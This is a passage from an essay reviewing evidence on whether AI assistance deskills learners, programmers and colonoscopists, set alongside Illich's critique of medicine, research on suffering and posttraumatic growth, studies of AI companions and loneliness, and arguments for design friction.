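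Students with books scored 28% on the practice problems, those with plain GPT-4 about 42%, and those with the hint version about 65%. In the exam, students who had used books scored 32% and those who had used plain GPT-4 about 27%. This difference is reported as a 17% reduction, which is correct but sounds larger than five percentage points. Students who had used the hint version did no better or worse than those with books. Practice and exam marks both counted towards final grades, so these students had a reason to try, unlike the adults who did fractions for a fixed fee.

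GPT-4 got the practice problems right only 51% of the time, but its mistakes do not seem to explain the students' exam results. Bastani and colleagues compared each exam problem with the similar problem the students had practised, and results were not clearly worse where GPT-4 had tended to reason wrongly. The students' most common message was a request for the answer, and the researchers conclude that they mostly used GPT-4 as a crutch. Today's models make far fewer errors in school mathematics, but using them this way would not give students any more practice.

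Students who had used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the hint version overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Asking people whether AI has weakened their skills therefore cannot replace testing them.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in research published by Anthropic, found a similar result among programmers. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the group that had the assistant averaged 50% and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The assistant also didn't clearly save time. The sample was small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, and a same-day quiz doesn't measure what the engineers would have known after a month of using the library.

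In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had consultants at Boston Consulting Group attempt data-science tasks in spring 2024 that most of them had never been trained for. A random half had ChatGPT and a short course in using it, and the others had a course in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow. Those with ChatGPT scored 49 points higher on a coding task, 20 higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction. Their coding scores came close to those of the company's own data scientists. But when both groups answered technical questions without ChatGPT, the group that had used it did no better than the other.

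This is evidence that the consultants with ChatGPT had not learned data science, but not that they lost anything. The consultants who struggled through the tasks with Google didn't know more afterwards either, so three hours may have been too short for anyone to learn much. Researchers also assigned 986 people but analysed only the 487 who finished both of their tasks, 260 with ChatGPT and 227 without. The people who gave up without ChatGPT may have been the weakest, which would make the remaining comparison group look better than it should. Wiles and colleagues found that their main results held up under a standard correction for this.

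### Learners who kept what they learned

Other learners gained from AI and kept the gain when they no longer had access to it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. A randomly chosen group could use ordinary ChatGPT, and the others could use the rest of the web. All the students then took a test without AI. Those who had been allowed to use ChatGPT scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, and the essays they then wrote without AI were clearer and more relevant than the other group's.

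Some of the first gain may have come from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the rules of that test more often. The authors think cheating explains at most a modest part of it. They also compared their result with 13 randomized experiments by other researchers. On average, AI raised later unaided results by 0.18 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 57th percentile. This average includes the Turkish students' loss but also many experiments with specially designed tutors, so it is a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary chatbot.

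An assistant seems to weaken people's ability to do the work it does for them, but it can strengthen another ability by giving them time to use it. This would explain why ChatGPT helped students in Vermont while GPT-4 harmed students in Turkey. The Turkish exam required the same kind of procedure that GPT-4 had just carried out for the students. The Middlebury test covered facts and mechanisms, which students learn by reading, and ChatGPT freed some time for that. Students allowed to use it spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching. The essays fit this explanation too. Among the students who mainly had ChatGPT draft text, the essays improved while they had it, but the improvement was gone a week later. Students had chosen how to use ChatGPT, though, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers.

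The best evidence that people keep such gains at work comes from customer service. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies based partly on how the company's best agents handled similar conversations. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and novices gained the most. When the assistant failed, agents who had been using it still worked faster than before they had it, and those who had used it longest kept the largest gains.

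This job gave the agents unusually good conditions for learning. They met the same problems repeatedly and read each suggestion before deciding whether to send it, so in effect they watched an expert work all day. An engineer who accepts two hundred lines of finished code may see the result but not how to arrive at it. Still, outages are short, and agents may get through an afternoon by remembering last week's phrases without having become better at diagnosing unfamiliar faults.

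### Colonoscopy in Poland and Norway

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise become cancer. AI systems now analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the AI was on. The 19 doctors had an average of about 28 years of experience. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without AI in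 the three months afterwards. A British specialist quoted in the ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* calls this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

The result is worrying, but the clinics changed in other ways over those six months. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking, and nobody recorded how long they spent. Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which lowers the chance of an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. Adjusting for age and sex left the fall about the same size, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks other differences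 between the patients probably remain.

The fall was largest in the clinics that started with the highest rates, which we would expect if some of those rates had been high by luck. The doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per patient as before. This is mildly reassuring, but these growths are rare enough that the study could have missed a real change.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, followed doctors for longer. It tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with a polyp of at least five millimetres, because this measure does not require a laboratory.

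| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI clearly helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. The researchers expected the benefit to last, but after adjusting for who did the examinations, Pedersen and colleagues found almost no change from before AI. The doctors' unadjusted rate in the last phase was higher, at 36.3%, but three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in that phase, so the rate mostly reflects the work of the others.

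Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times what they had been before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that interval, but it is also uncertain (0.53 to 0.89). The two studies also measured different things, as the Norwegian count omits the smallest polyps, which are the easiest to overlook.

Another difference is that the Polish doctors switched between days with AI and days without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may be real but may fade once a doctor gets used to searching unaided again. If so, a hospital that gives up AI faces little lasting harm, and brief outages are the greater risk. However, their trial had no group that never used AI. Some doctors took about two years to complete it, and experience gained in that time could have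 hidden a loss of skill.

Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest learning rather than deskilling. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better work. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a three-year study of doctors who used AI a reassuring signal. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm doesn't establish how large or lasting the effect is. That seems right, since the Polish study gives good reason to test for deskilling but not enough evidence to assume it.

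### How often AI has to be available

Even if doctors do become worse without AI, patients may be better off overall, because most of them may be examined with it. Whether they are depends on how often the help is there. It pays if

p × a + (1 − p) × u′ > u

where *p* is the share of occasions on which AI is available, *a* is the result with AI, *u* is the old unaided result and *u′* is the unaided result after people have come to rely on AI. Solving for *p* gives the break-even point:

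p > (u − u′) ÷ (a − u′)

The numerator is what people have lost, and the denominator is what AI now adds to their reduced ability. The Polish clinics had *u* = 28.4 and *u′* = 22.4. Suppose AI adds 8 points, about the average gain in randomized trials (Zhou gives 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without), so that *a* = 30.4. The break-even point is then 6 ÷ 8, which means AI has to be available 75% of the time to make up for the loss. If it is available less often, patients would have been better off if the clinic had never bought it.

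However, the study's own detection rate for examinations with AI was only 25.3%. With that figure, the break-even point is 6 ÷ 2.9, or 207% of patients, which is impossible. Even if the clinics had used AI for every patient, they would have found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before they had it. They used AI for 53% of patients in the second period and found adenomas in 24% of patients overall, compared with 28.4% earlier.

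This conclusion holds only if 28.4% is the right value for *u*, the share of patients in whom doctors would have found adenomas if AI had never arrived. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, and the right value for them is 22.4%. Then nobody lost any skill, AI added 2.9 points, and it raised overall detection however rarely it was available. The same three percentages are therefore consistent with AI never improving overall detection and with AI always improving it. A trial could distinguish between these possibilities if it randomly chose which clinics got AI and measured unaided detection in all of them over the same months.

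Budzyń and colleagues add that trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI. Most trials compare examinations with AI to examinations without it, often by doctors who use both, and AI may already have made those doctors worse at working without it. In Poland, a trial confined to the second period would have measured a gain of 2.9 points from AI but not the possible loss of 6. Zhou finds any exaggeration hard to judge without knowing whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

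The uncertainty in the fall alone makes the break-even estimate very imprecise. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so if AI adds 8 points, the break-even availability could be anywhere from 20% to more than 100%. For the less experienced Norwegians, AI was worth having at any availability, because it raised their results and left their unaided ability about the same. For their experienced colleagues, AI produced no measurable gain to offset any loss.

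The formula treats *u′* as fixed, but someone who uses AI every day may well lose more skill than someone who uses it every other day. It also weights every occasion equally. An assistant that works 99% of the time passes easily on average, but the other 1% might include the night of a flood, when networks fail and decisions are hardest. Bastani and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's advice that pilots limit their use of autopilot so that they can still fly well on the rare occasions when it fails.

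### Which skills people can afford to lose

In an example from Sharma and colleagues, forgetting how to navigate by the stars does not disempower people who have satellite navigation, because satellites do the job better almost everywhere and for almost everyone. By the same standard, most people could forget how to do long division without being disempowered, but losing the ability to tell whether a landlord is cheating them would disempower them.

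The example also shows that a society may need a skill that most of its members can do without. The United States Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable navigation satellites. A few thousand trained people and some good textbooks are enough to preserve such a skill, provided that someone keeps funding the training even when nobody needs it.

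Some skills matter because people need them to learn others. Liu and colleagues argue that a child who never masters fractions can't go on to algebra, even though any phone can add fractions. An accountant who has forgotten how to add them has lost little. The same assistant can harm a child and merely save an adult some time, so a school can't rely on an employer's trial with experienced staff to decide what to allow.

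The hardest case is a skill that people need to check the AI's work. The break-even formula treats *a*, the result with AI, as independent of *u′*, but someone who has lost the skill may also catch fewer of the AI's errors. Suppose a model diagnoses 95 patients in 100 correctly, and a skilled checker catches three of the five errors, leaving two. If her skill fades and she catches only one, four remain. Accuracy falls only from 98% to 96%, but twice as many patients receive a wrong diagnosis.

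Even experts whose skills are intact don't always catch AI's errors. In studies that Sánchez reviews, doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and physicians trained in AI's limits still followed bad advice. Using AI doesn't seem to teach people where it fails. After the experiment at Boston Consulting Group, the consultants who had worked with ChatGPT were worse than the others at predicting which problems it could solve.

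Checkers can also do harm by overruling correct answers. If the skilled checker in the example overturned five right answers while catching three wrong ones, accuracy would be 93%, worse than the model alone. In a randomized trial Sánchez describes, physicians diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. That was one trial with an old model and tidy case descriptions, but it is evidence against the assumption that a human check always improves the result.

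The claim that people must keep a skill so that they can check the AI therefore needs testing for each task. A hospital could insert known errors into the AI's output, in a setting where they can't harm patients, and count how many errors the doctors catch and how many correct answers they overturn. If skilled doctors improve the results, the hospital has good reason to pay for regular practice without AI. If they make the results worse, the remaining reasons to keep the skill are AI outages and the skill's other uses. The hospital would have to repeat the test with each new model.

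### What tests of individuals miss

None of these experiments could have detected a loss at Illich's cultural level, because they compare individuals who live in the same society. If universal use of AI led schools to drop fractions, or made it seem odd to work something out by hand, the change would affect both groups in an experiment equally and so would not appear as a difference between them.

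One cannot estimate the effect on a society by multiplying a small individual effect by the number of users. A six-point gap on three fraction problems, measured minutes after people lost access to GPT-5, does not mean that a nation is six points worse at arithmetic. People may recover by the next day, and schools may respond by setting more work without AI. Tests of individuals can also understate the harm. Doctors with 28 years of experience could all keep their skills until they retire, while the trainees beside them never acquire any. Tests of the older doctors would show no problem until nobody was left to teach the next generation.

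Evidence about a culture would have to come from comparing generations. A country could give each year's 15-year-olds the same tasks, without AI, for twenty years and compare regions where schools adopted AI early with regions where they adopted it late. It could also count the people who can teach a skill and ask whether people still expect adults to have it.

The experiments also tested fractions, Python and adenoma detection, which are convenient because the answers are right or wrong, but Illich worried about how people deal with pain, loss and each other. A closer test would take people who have brought their quarrels to an assistant for a year, ask them to handle the next one alone, and then ask the other person in the quarrel how it went.

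## Deciding which hardships are worth keeping

Someone who has taken every quarrel to an assistant for a year may handle the next one badly without it. That matters only if people have some reason to handle quarrels without help. Illich believed they had reason to go through much worse hardships. In *Medical Nemesis* he writes that cultural iatrogenesis sets in when medicine weakens people's will "to suffer their reality".

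Illich used "suffering" to mean how a person actively responds to the sensation of pain, with the help of a culture. The chapter on pain in *Medical Nemesis* lists four kinds of help that every culture gives: words, drugs, myths and models. A medieval villager could cry out in ways the neighbours understood, take poppy or wine, blame the pain on Adam's sin and try to bear it as a saint would. Culture also gave people images of death, such as the Dance of Death, a favourite subject of late medieval art in which a skeleton leads away people of every rank. By 1930, according to the book's chapter on death, an artist could show a smiling man in a white coat crushing the skeleton with a medical reference book.

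### Illich's argument in six steps

Illich never sets out the argument in order, but it seems to run like this:

1. People will always have some pain, sickness and grief, and all of them will die.
2. How badly they suffer depends partly on what they take their pain to mean.
3. Traditional cultures taught meanings and habits that made suffering bearable.
4. Medicine drives these out by treating all pain as a fault for experts to remove.
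5. Medicine has nothing equally good to offer for the suffering it can't remove.
6. Therefore medicine makes people worse at bearing the suffering that remains.

Some suffering will almost certainly remain. The New York Review of Books quotes Philip Rhodes, a doctor who thought Illich understood very little about medicine but agreed that some ailments "just have to be borne".

The claim about meaning also has good support. Illich cites the American anaesthetist Henry Beecher on soldiers wounded at Anzio, in Italy, who refused morphine because they hoped their wounds would get them home. Beecher later reported that 32% of wounded soldiers wanted a narcotic, compared with 83% of civilians with surgical wounds. Shock and exhaustion may explain part of the difference. The soldiers were also responding to good news rather than practising a learned art of suffering.

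Illich's account of traditional cultures is weaker. He draws on anthropology and religious history but has no measure of how well people bore hardship. His own chapter on death also includes evidence that complicates his account. He writes that hunters and nomads usually killed their old people, and that "primitive" societies looked for somebody to blame for every death, with a witch-hunt when a chief died. A witch-hunt does give a death meaning, but it harms the person accused.

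Medicine also doesn't always drive out meaning. In 1967 Cicely Saunders, an English nurse who had retrained as a doctor, opened St Christopher's Hospice in London. Her staff gave dying patients morphine at regular intervals, before the pain came back. They also spoke of "total pain", which included fear, family troubles and loss of faith. A patient who isn't in agony can talk to her children. Years before Illich published his book, Saunders had shown that relief and meaning can go together.

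Even if all six steps held, they wouldn't show that medicine leaves people worse off. A rough sum shows what is missing:

total suffering = pain that remains × how badly people bear it

If medicine removes half of all pain, people would have to bear the rest more than twice as badly to end up worse off, and if it removes nine-tenths, more than ten times as badly. Illich gives no reason to think medicine weakens people's ability to bear pain that much. He would probably have rejected this calculation, since he complained that progress had come to mean reducing the total amount of suffering, but then he needs some other reason to value a hardship.

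### Three reasons to keep a hardship

Suppose a man has to give a eulogy for his father and could ask an AI assistant to write it. A friend might tell him to write it himself because he will learn to find words for grief, because the speech will be worth more if he has struggled over it, or because the grief he feels while writing will deepen his life. Illich doesn't distinguish between such reasons, though each needs a different defence.

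In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), the philosopher of technology Shannon Vallor argues that people become patient and compassionate largely through the hard work of looking after others, so those who leave this work to robots may never acquire these virtues. The philosopher John Doris doubts that virtues carry over so readily from one situation to another. In *Lack of Character* (2002), he collects experiments in which small changes in circumstance, such as being in a hurry, strongly affected whether people helped a stranger. If he is right, a man who nurses his father may become better at nursing without becoming much more patient or compassionate in the rest of his life.

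Mental training seems to have a similar limit. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note that it improves people's performance on the task they practise but rarely their general abilities. They take this as a reason to doubt that relying on AI will erode basic cognitive abilities, although it may well erode particular skills.

Disagreements about which hardships are worth keeping are disagreements about facts. Anyone who defends a hardship as training should be able to name the ability it builds and show that people who skip the hardship lack that ability. Researchers have begun to do this for arithmetic and reading by taking AI away partway through a task. The defender also has to show that nothing gentler would work as well. Pupils now learn Latin without the threat of caning, for example, though schoolboys once learned it that way.

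Hardship can also help make an achievement valuable. Gwen Bradford argues in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement is a difficult process that competently leads to a result, and that overcoming the difficulty is valuable because it exercises the will. In *Against frictionless AI* (2026), the psychologists Zohar, Bloom and Inzlicht contrast hiking to a summit with taking the chairlift, and report that people wanted as much money for their own mediocre writing as for more polished prose composed with AI.

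Bioethicists have used the same argument against drugs that enhance people's abilities. Lisa Forsberg and Anthony Skelton examined it in *Achievement and Enhancement* (2020) and concluded that such help can reduce an achievement in some cases but poses no unusual threat. Ordinary equipment, such as a hiker's boots, also makes achievements easier. The argument also applies only when doing the task oneself is much of the point. Patients want an operation to succeed, so a surgeon has no reason to make it harder by using a blunt scalpel. And people can usually choose to keep this kind of difficulty, as marathon runners do even though they could drive. They have a real complaint when they can't, like the programmer whose employer won't let her write her own code.

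The idea that suffering itself deepens a life is much harder to defend. Michael Brady's *Suffering and Virtue* (2018) argues that people need suffering to develop qualities such as courage, compassion and wisdom, but this mostly makes suffering a kind of training again. Imagine two equally wise and kind women, only one of whom had to suffer to become so. The one who suffered may have achieved more, but it is hard to see why the pain as such makes her life better.

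Grief is probably the best case for keeping a hardship. The President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body then led by Leon Kass, warned in *Beyond Therapy* (2003) that drugs that dull memories of terrible events could make the events seem less terrible than they were. A mother who felt nothing at her son's funeral because of a tablet would be missing part of the truth about his death. The legal scholar Adam Kolber replied in *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006) that such worries don't justify broad restrictions on drugs that might help people disabled by traumatic memories. Both points seem right. The Council's argument supports keeping enough grief to recognize a loss, but it doesn't support enduring ten years of nightmares or the pain of a kidney stone.

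Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived Auschwitz, helped spread the idea that people can find meaning in suffering. He insisted that this applied only to suffering they couldn't avoid, and called unnecessary suffering masochistic. Illich is less careful about this, which is the weakest part of his critique. He defines good health as including the ability "to feel alive in pleasure and in pain", as though a person who never had the pain would be less healthy.

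### Labour pains

People have a motive to find value in suffering they can't avoid. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this kind of bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Anyone who thinks it would be bad to have less of something should say whether it would be good to have more, and if not, why the present amount is right. Labour in childbirth can last three hours or thirty, so if the pain deepened mothers' lives, there would be a case for prolonging the short labours, which nobody proposes. Even if the ideal amount of pain lies somewhere in the middle, it would be a remarkable coincidence if women had been getting that amount before anaesthetics.

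In 1847 James Young Simpson, an Edinburgh obstetrician, began giving women in labour ether and then chloroform. He also published a pamphlet that year answering religious objections based on the verse in Genesis where God condemns Eve to bear children in sorrow. Historians have since found less opposition from the clergy than legend suggests. Some doctors did defend labour pain. Charles Meigs, an obstetrician in Philadelphia, told Simpson that he regarded a labour pain as a "desirable, salutary, and conservative manifestation of life-force".

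Meigs also thought, with reason, that anaesthetics were dangerous. A fifteen-year-old English girl died under chloroform in January 1848 while having a toenail removed. Safer methods could address that objection but not his praise of the pain, which would have counted just as much against a perfectly safe drug.

Meigs never had to give birth himself. Illich expected a similar complaint about his own views, and wrote that the word "suffering" now suggested a rich man's condescension towards the poor. Hektoen International's *Ivan Illich after almost half a century* accuses him of finding patients insufficiently stoic, and remarks that he enjoyed expensive food and fine wines. But Illich lived for years with a painful tumour, and The American Conservative published a defence of his views by a migraine sufferer who had welcomed a headache that matched the sadness of losing a father. The charge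 of hypocrisy therefore fails in at least some cases. Still, both writers chose to bear pain they could have tried to treat, and their choice is no reason to withhold relief from someone who would choose differently.

### Was Illich against painkillers?

Illich's defenders can reply that he attacked the ambition to abolish all pain and had no quarrel with particular painkillers.

Much of the text supports this. In *Medical Nemesis*, Illich lists opium, coca, massage and acupuncture among the ways cultures have helped people manage pain, and he speaks well of "free access to analgesics". He hopes for a renewed art of suffering that includes "the competent use of new techniques". He says it was unthinkable in older European cultures that a priest, politician or physician should ideally always destroy pain. Smoking opium for his tumour was consistent with this. In a later essay, he asked only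 for "reasonable limits" on conventional health care and invited readers to cultivate the art of suffering alongside the art of living.

Illich goes further in other passages. He writes that "only pain perceived as curable is intolerable", which is false, since many people with incurable cancer find their pain intolerable. He also claims that as people have become less sensitive to pain, their capacity for simple pleasures has declined equally, so that they need noise and violence to feel alive. Here he is objecting to the amount of relief, whatever the ambition behind it. He gives no evidence for the claim, and for someone in chronic pain the opposite is more likely, because relief may let her enjoy a meal again. He even suggests that the numbness of Hiroshima's survivors might help us understand a society in which pain medicine has taken over.

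The reply is therefore right about what Illich permitted, but it doesn't cover everything he wrote. He also never explains how a doctor could tell acceptable relief from too much. Hardly any doctor would disagree with the milder version of his view in Social Science Space, in which reasonable people try to avoid suffering and death but don't let fear of them control their lives.

### Growth that people report and growth that researchers measure

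Many people say that adversity changed them for the better. Psychologists call this posttraumatic growth, and usually measure it with a questionnaire that Richard Tedeschi and Lawrence Calhoun published in 1996. Respondents rate how much they have changed since the event, for example in how close they feel to others or how much they appreciate life. In *The Prevalence of Moderate-to-High Posttraumatic Growth* (2019), Wu and colleagues pooled 26 studies and found that about half of the participants reported at least moderate growth.

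To answer such a questionnaire, people have to compare themselves with a past self they may not remember well:

reported growth = how I am now − how I remember being before

Suppose a woman would have rated her closeness to her friends at 6 out of 10 before her divorce, and rates it at 6 now. If she remembers it as having been a 4, she will report two points of growth although her closeness hasn't changed.

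Frazier and colleagues tested this in *Does Self-Reported Posttraumatic Growth Reflect Genuine Positive Change?* (2009). They measured the relevant qualities in a large group of students twice, some weeks apart. Between the two measurements, 122 of the students went through a traumatic event. The growth these students reported was only weakly related to how much their scores had changed. Those who reported more growth also tended to have become more distressed, whereas those whose scores improved tended to have become less distressed. A few weeks may be too short for real growth, but the students were already reporting growth.

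Studies that follow people over time offer only slightly more support for the idea that suffering leads to growth. *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2019) combined 122 of them. Self-esteem, relationships and a sense of mastery tended to improve after bad events, but they also improved after good ones. In most of the studies with a comparison group, people who hadn't been through the event changed about as much as those who had. The researchers found no real growth in meaning or spirituality, where Illich would most have expected it.

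The best evidence that hardship can benefit people concerns moderate amounts. Seery, Holman and Silver followed 2,398 Americans for *Whatever Does Not Kill Us* (2010). Those who had been through some adversity were less distressed and more satisfied with life than those who reported either none or a great deal. This may be because some adversity toughens people, or because those who report none have led unusually isolated lives and had nobody to lose.

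Someone's claim that an illness made her a better person is weak evidence that it did. She may judge this no better than the programmers in METR's study judged their own speed. The belief may still comfort her, and nobody needs to argue her out of it.

### Loneliness as a signal

The psychologist Paul Bloom has defended both using AI to relieve loneliness and leaving some loneliness unrelieved. *What's Wrong with Having an AI Friend?* (Nautilus, 2025) quotes his view, from a New Yorker article, that AI companions can be better company than many real people. In the interview, he imagines an eighty-year-old woman with dementia whom nobody visits. A chatbot would talk to her for hours, however often she repeated herself, and he asks what could be better.

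In their later article, Zohar and colleagues describe loneliness as a biological signal like hunger or pain. It gets people to ring a neglected friend or accept an invitation they would normally decline, and it makes them work harder at the relationships they have. An AI companion may soothe the feeling without supplying what they lack, much as a pill could suppress hunger without feeding them. They would then stop looking for friends. The companion also rarely disagrees with them or needs anything, so they get little practice at compromise.

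This argument is about training and motivation, and it doesn't require loneliness to be good in itself. It is weakest in assuming that the signal works. John Cacioppo, whose research the article draws on, also found that lasting loneliness makes people more alert to signs of rejection, which can lead them to withdraw. Someone who has been lonely for five years may be less likely to phone a friend than someone who has been lonely for a week, because they expect the friend not to answer.

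The signal is also useless to someone who can't act on it. Zohar and colleagues say it would be cruel to deny AI companions to an 85-year-old widow without family or friends, or to someone whose disability keeps them at home. That seems clearly right. But whether people have company depends partly on others. If a care home buys AI companions for its residents and then ends its visiting scheme, the residents' isolation becomes a social harm in Illich's sense, even if every resident likes theirs.

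### What happened when researchers added or removed the chatbot

An AI companion can make people feel less lonely for a while. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues (*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*), talking to one helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos.

A longer trial found neither this benefit nor any harm. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants did this daily for 21 days, and chatting made no overall difference to their loneliness or their relationships with people. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. A trial of this size could easily miss a small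 effect. Participants also used Replika because researchers asked them to, and people who seek out a companion themselves may react differently.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people given access to ChatGPT. Heavier users ended up lonelier and spent less time with others. But the researchers randomized only the type of chatbot and conversation, and participants decided how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The review *Emotional AI and the rise of pseudo-intimacy* describes findings of this kind as preliminary and short-term.

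The most informative trial is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Of these users, 84.4% named productivity as their most frequent use of AI. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group (an effect of −0.10, p = 0.03), spent more time socializing and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after they had gone back to AI (−0.16, p = 0.02).

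This result doesn't fit Bloom's argument well. If AI had been soothing these people's loneliness, they should have felt lonelier without it, at least at first. Their written answers suggest a different explanation, which is that they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to ChatGPT. A man who asks his neighbour how to fix a tap gets a conversation as well as advice. An assistant that gives equally good advice removes his reason to ask the neighbour, whether or not he was lonely. Illich would have recognized this loss, because it concerns what people used to do for each other.

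The trial's participants knew they had given up AI, and may have filled the time with friends because they thought they were supposed to. The effect was small, and a p-value of 0.03 isn't strong evidence by itself. The estimate was also larger after people had resumed using AI, which is odd, although new habits could explain it. Even so, the trial is better evidence of cause than any survey.

### Young people with AI companions

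Surveys mostly show who uses AI companions. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains the link.

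Judging by their other answers, AI is unlikely to have replaced friendship for most of these young people. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, and in most countries they were more likely to rate their AI companionship as middling than as either good or bad. Those with no friendships of any kind stood out for having no trusted adult outside the family, so asking about adults may be a better way to find isolated teenagers than asking about chatbots.

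AI use can also go along with less isolation. Spark & Stitch Institute's *Getting Closer* describes a study of teenagers in which those who did not use AI were the most isolated, while the largest group used it often, within limits, and had the strongest social lives. The non-users were also the poorest group, which may explain both their isolation and why they did not use AI. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. But this does not show that AI companionship caused the decline, which may have begun before the person downloaded the app.

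### The case for friction

Researchers who want AI to leave some difficulty in place call that difficulty friction. Zohar and colleagues think its value follows an inverted U, so a moderate amount helps people learn and find meaning, while too much overwhelms them. *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in Science, objects to flattering AI because it distorts people's social judgments and behaviour.

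Zohar and colleagues ask whether their argument would also count against washing machines and spellcheckers, which remove effort too. They answer that AI targets intellectual work, and that it removes far more of the effort. The first answer isn't very convincing, because writing also took over intellectual work. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which a king warns that writing will weaken memory. The second answer is better, because a person using AI can go from a vague idea to a finished essay without thinking much in between. But the inverted U doesn't show how much effort is best, which has to be found through experiments on particular tasks.

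There are a few relevant experiments. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), 119 of 297 participants copied the text of their assignment into the AI instead of deciding for themselves what to ask, even though there was a bonus for the best work. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites research by Qin and colleagues in which writers who came up with ideas before getting AI help had more original ones than those who had help from the start. The paper adds that later help isn't always better, and suggests giving people access once they have engaged with the task rather than after a fixed delay.

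Friction may also fail to help the people it is meant for. *Drag or Traction* (2026) describes how individual designers reacted when researchers made AI's suggestions slower, fragmented or harder to interpret. One designer, who never copied whole ideas, easily worked the obstacles into their process. Another, who pasted AI output word for word when it came easily, found the obstacles a waste of effort and rejected them. Two cases are weak evidence, but a user who rejects the friction in one assistant can usually switch to another with less.

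Zohar and colleagues would give the young more friction than the old, because the young still have to learn how to persevere and make friends. Age is a fair first guess but will sometimes be wrong. A seventy-year-old man whose wife arranged their whole social life may need to learn to make friends, and has plenty of neighbours to practise with. A fifteen-year-old who is too ill to leave the house may have nobody to practise with this year, and could reasonably use a chatbot in the meantime.

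## Learning from the dispute over aid dependency

Researchers have been testing AI's effects on people's abilities for only a few years. Economists have debated for more than fifty years whether foreign aid weakens the countries that receive it, and they can now draw on large trials, ten-year follow-ups and the sudden aid cuts of 2025.

Illich entered this dispute before he wrote about medicine. Cayley's *Ivan Illich* explains that Illich thought missionary work in Latin America had more to do with exporting institutions that worked badly than with preaching the Gospel. In April 1968 he made a similar complaint in "To Hell with Good Intentions", a speech to American students who planned to volunteer in Mexican villages that summer. He told them that they would end up as salesmen for the American middle-class way of life, since they knew no other, and that they understood too little of the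 language to find out what the villagers thought of them. He invited them to come to Mexico to study and climb its mountains, but not to help.

The speech offers no evidence that volunteers had left any village worse off. Its most useful point is Illich's advice that students who insisted on working with the poor should at least choose "the poor who can tell you to go to hell". On this view, the other person's power to refuse matters more than the helper's motives. A tenant in Chicago can tell a tiresome volunteer to leave, in a language they both speak, but a Mexican farmer facing a party of foreign guests usually can't.

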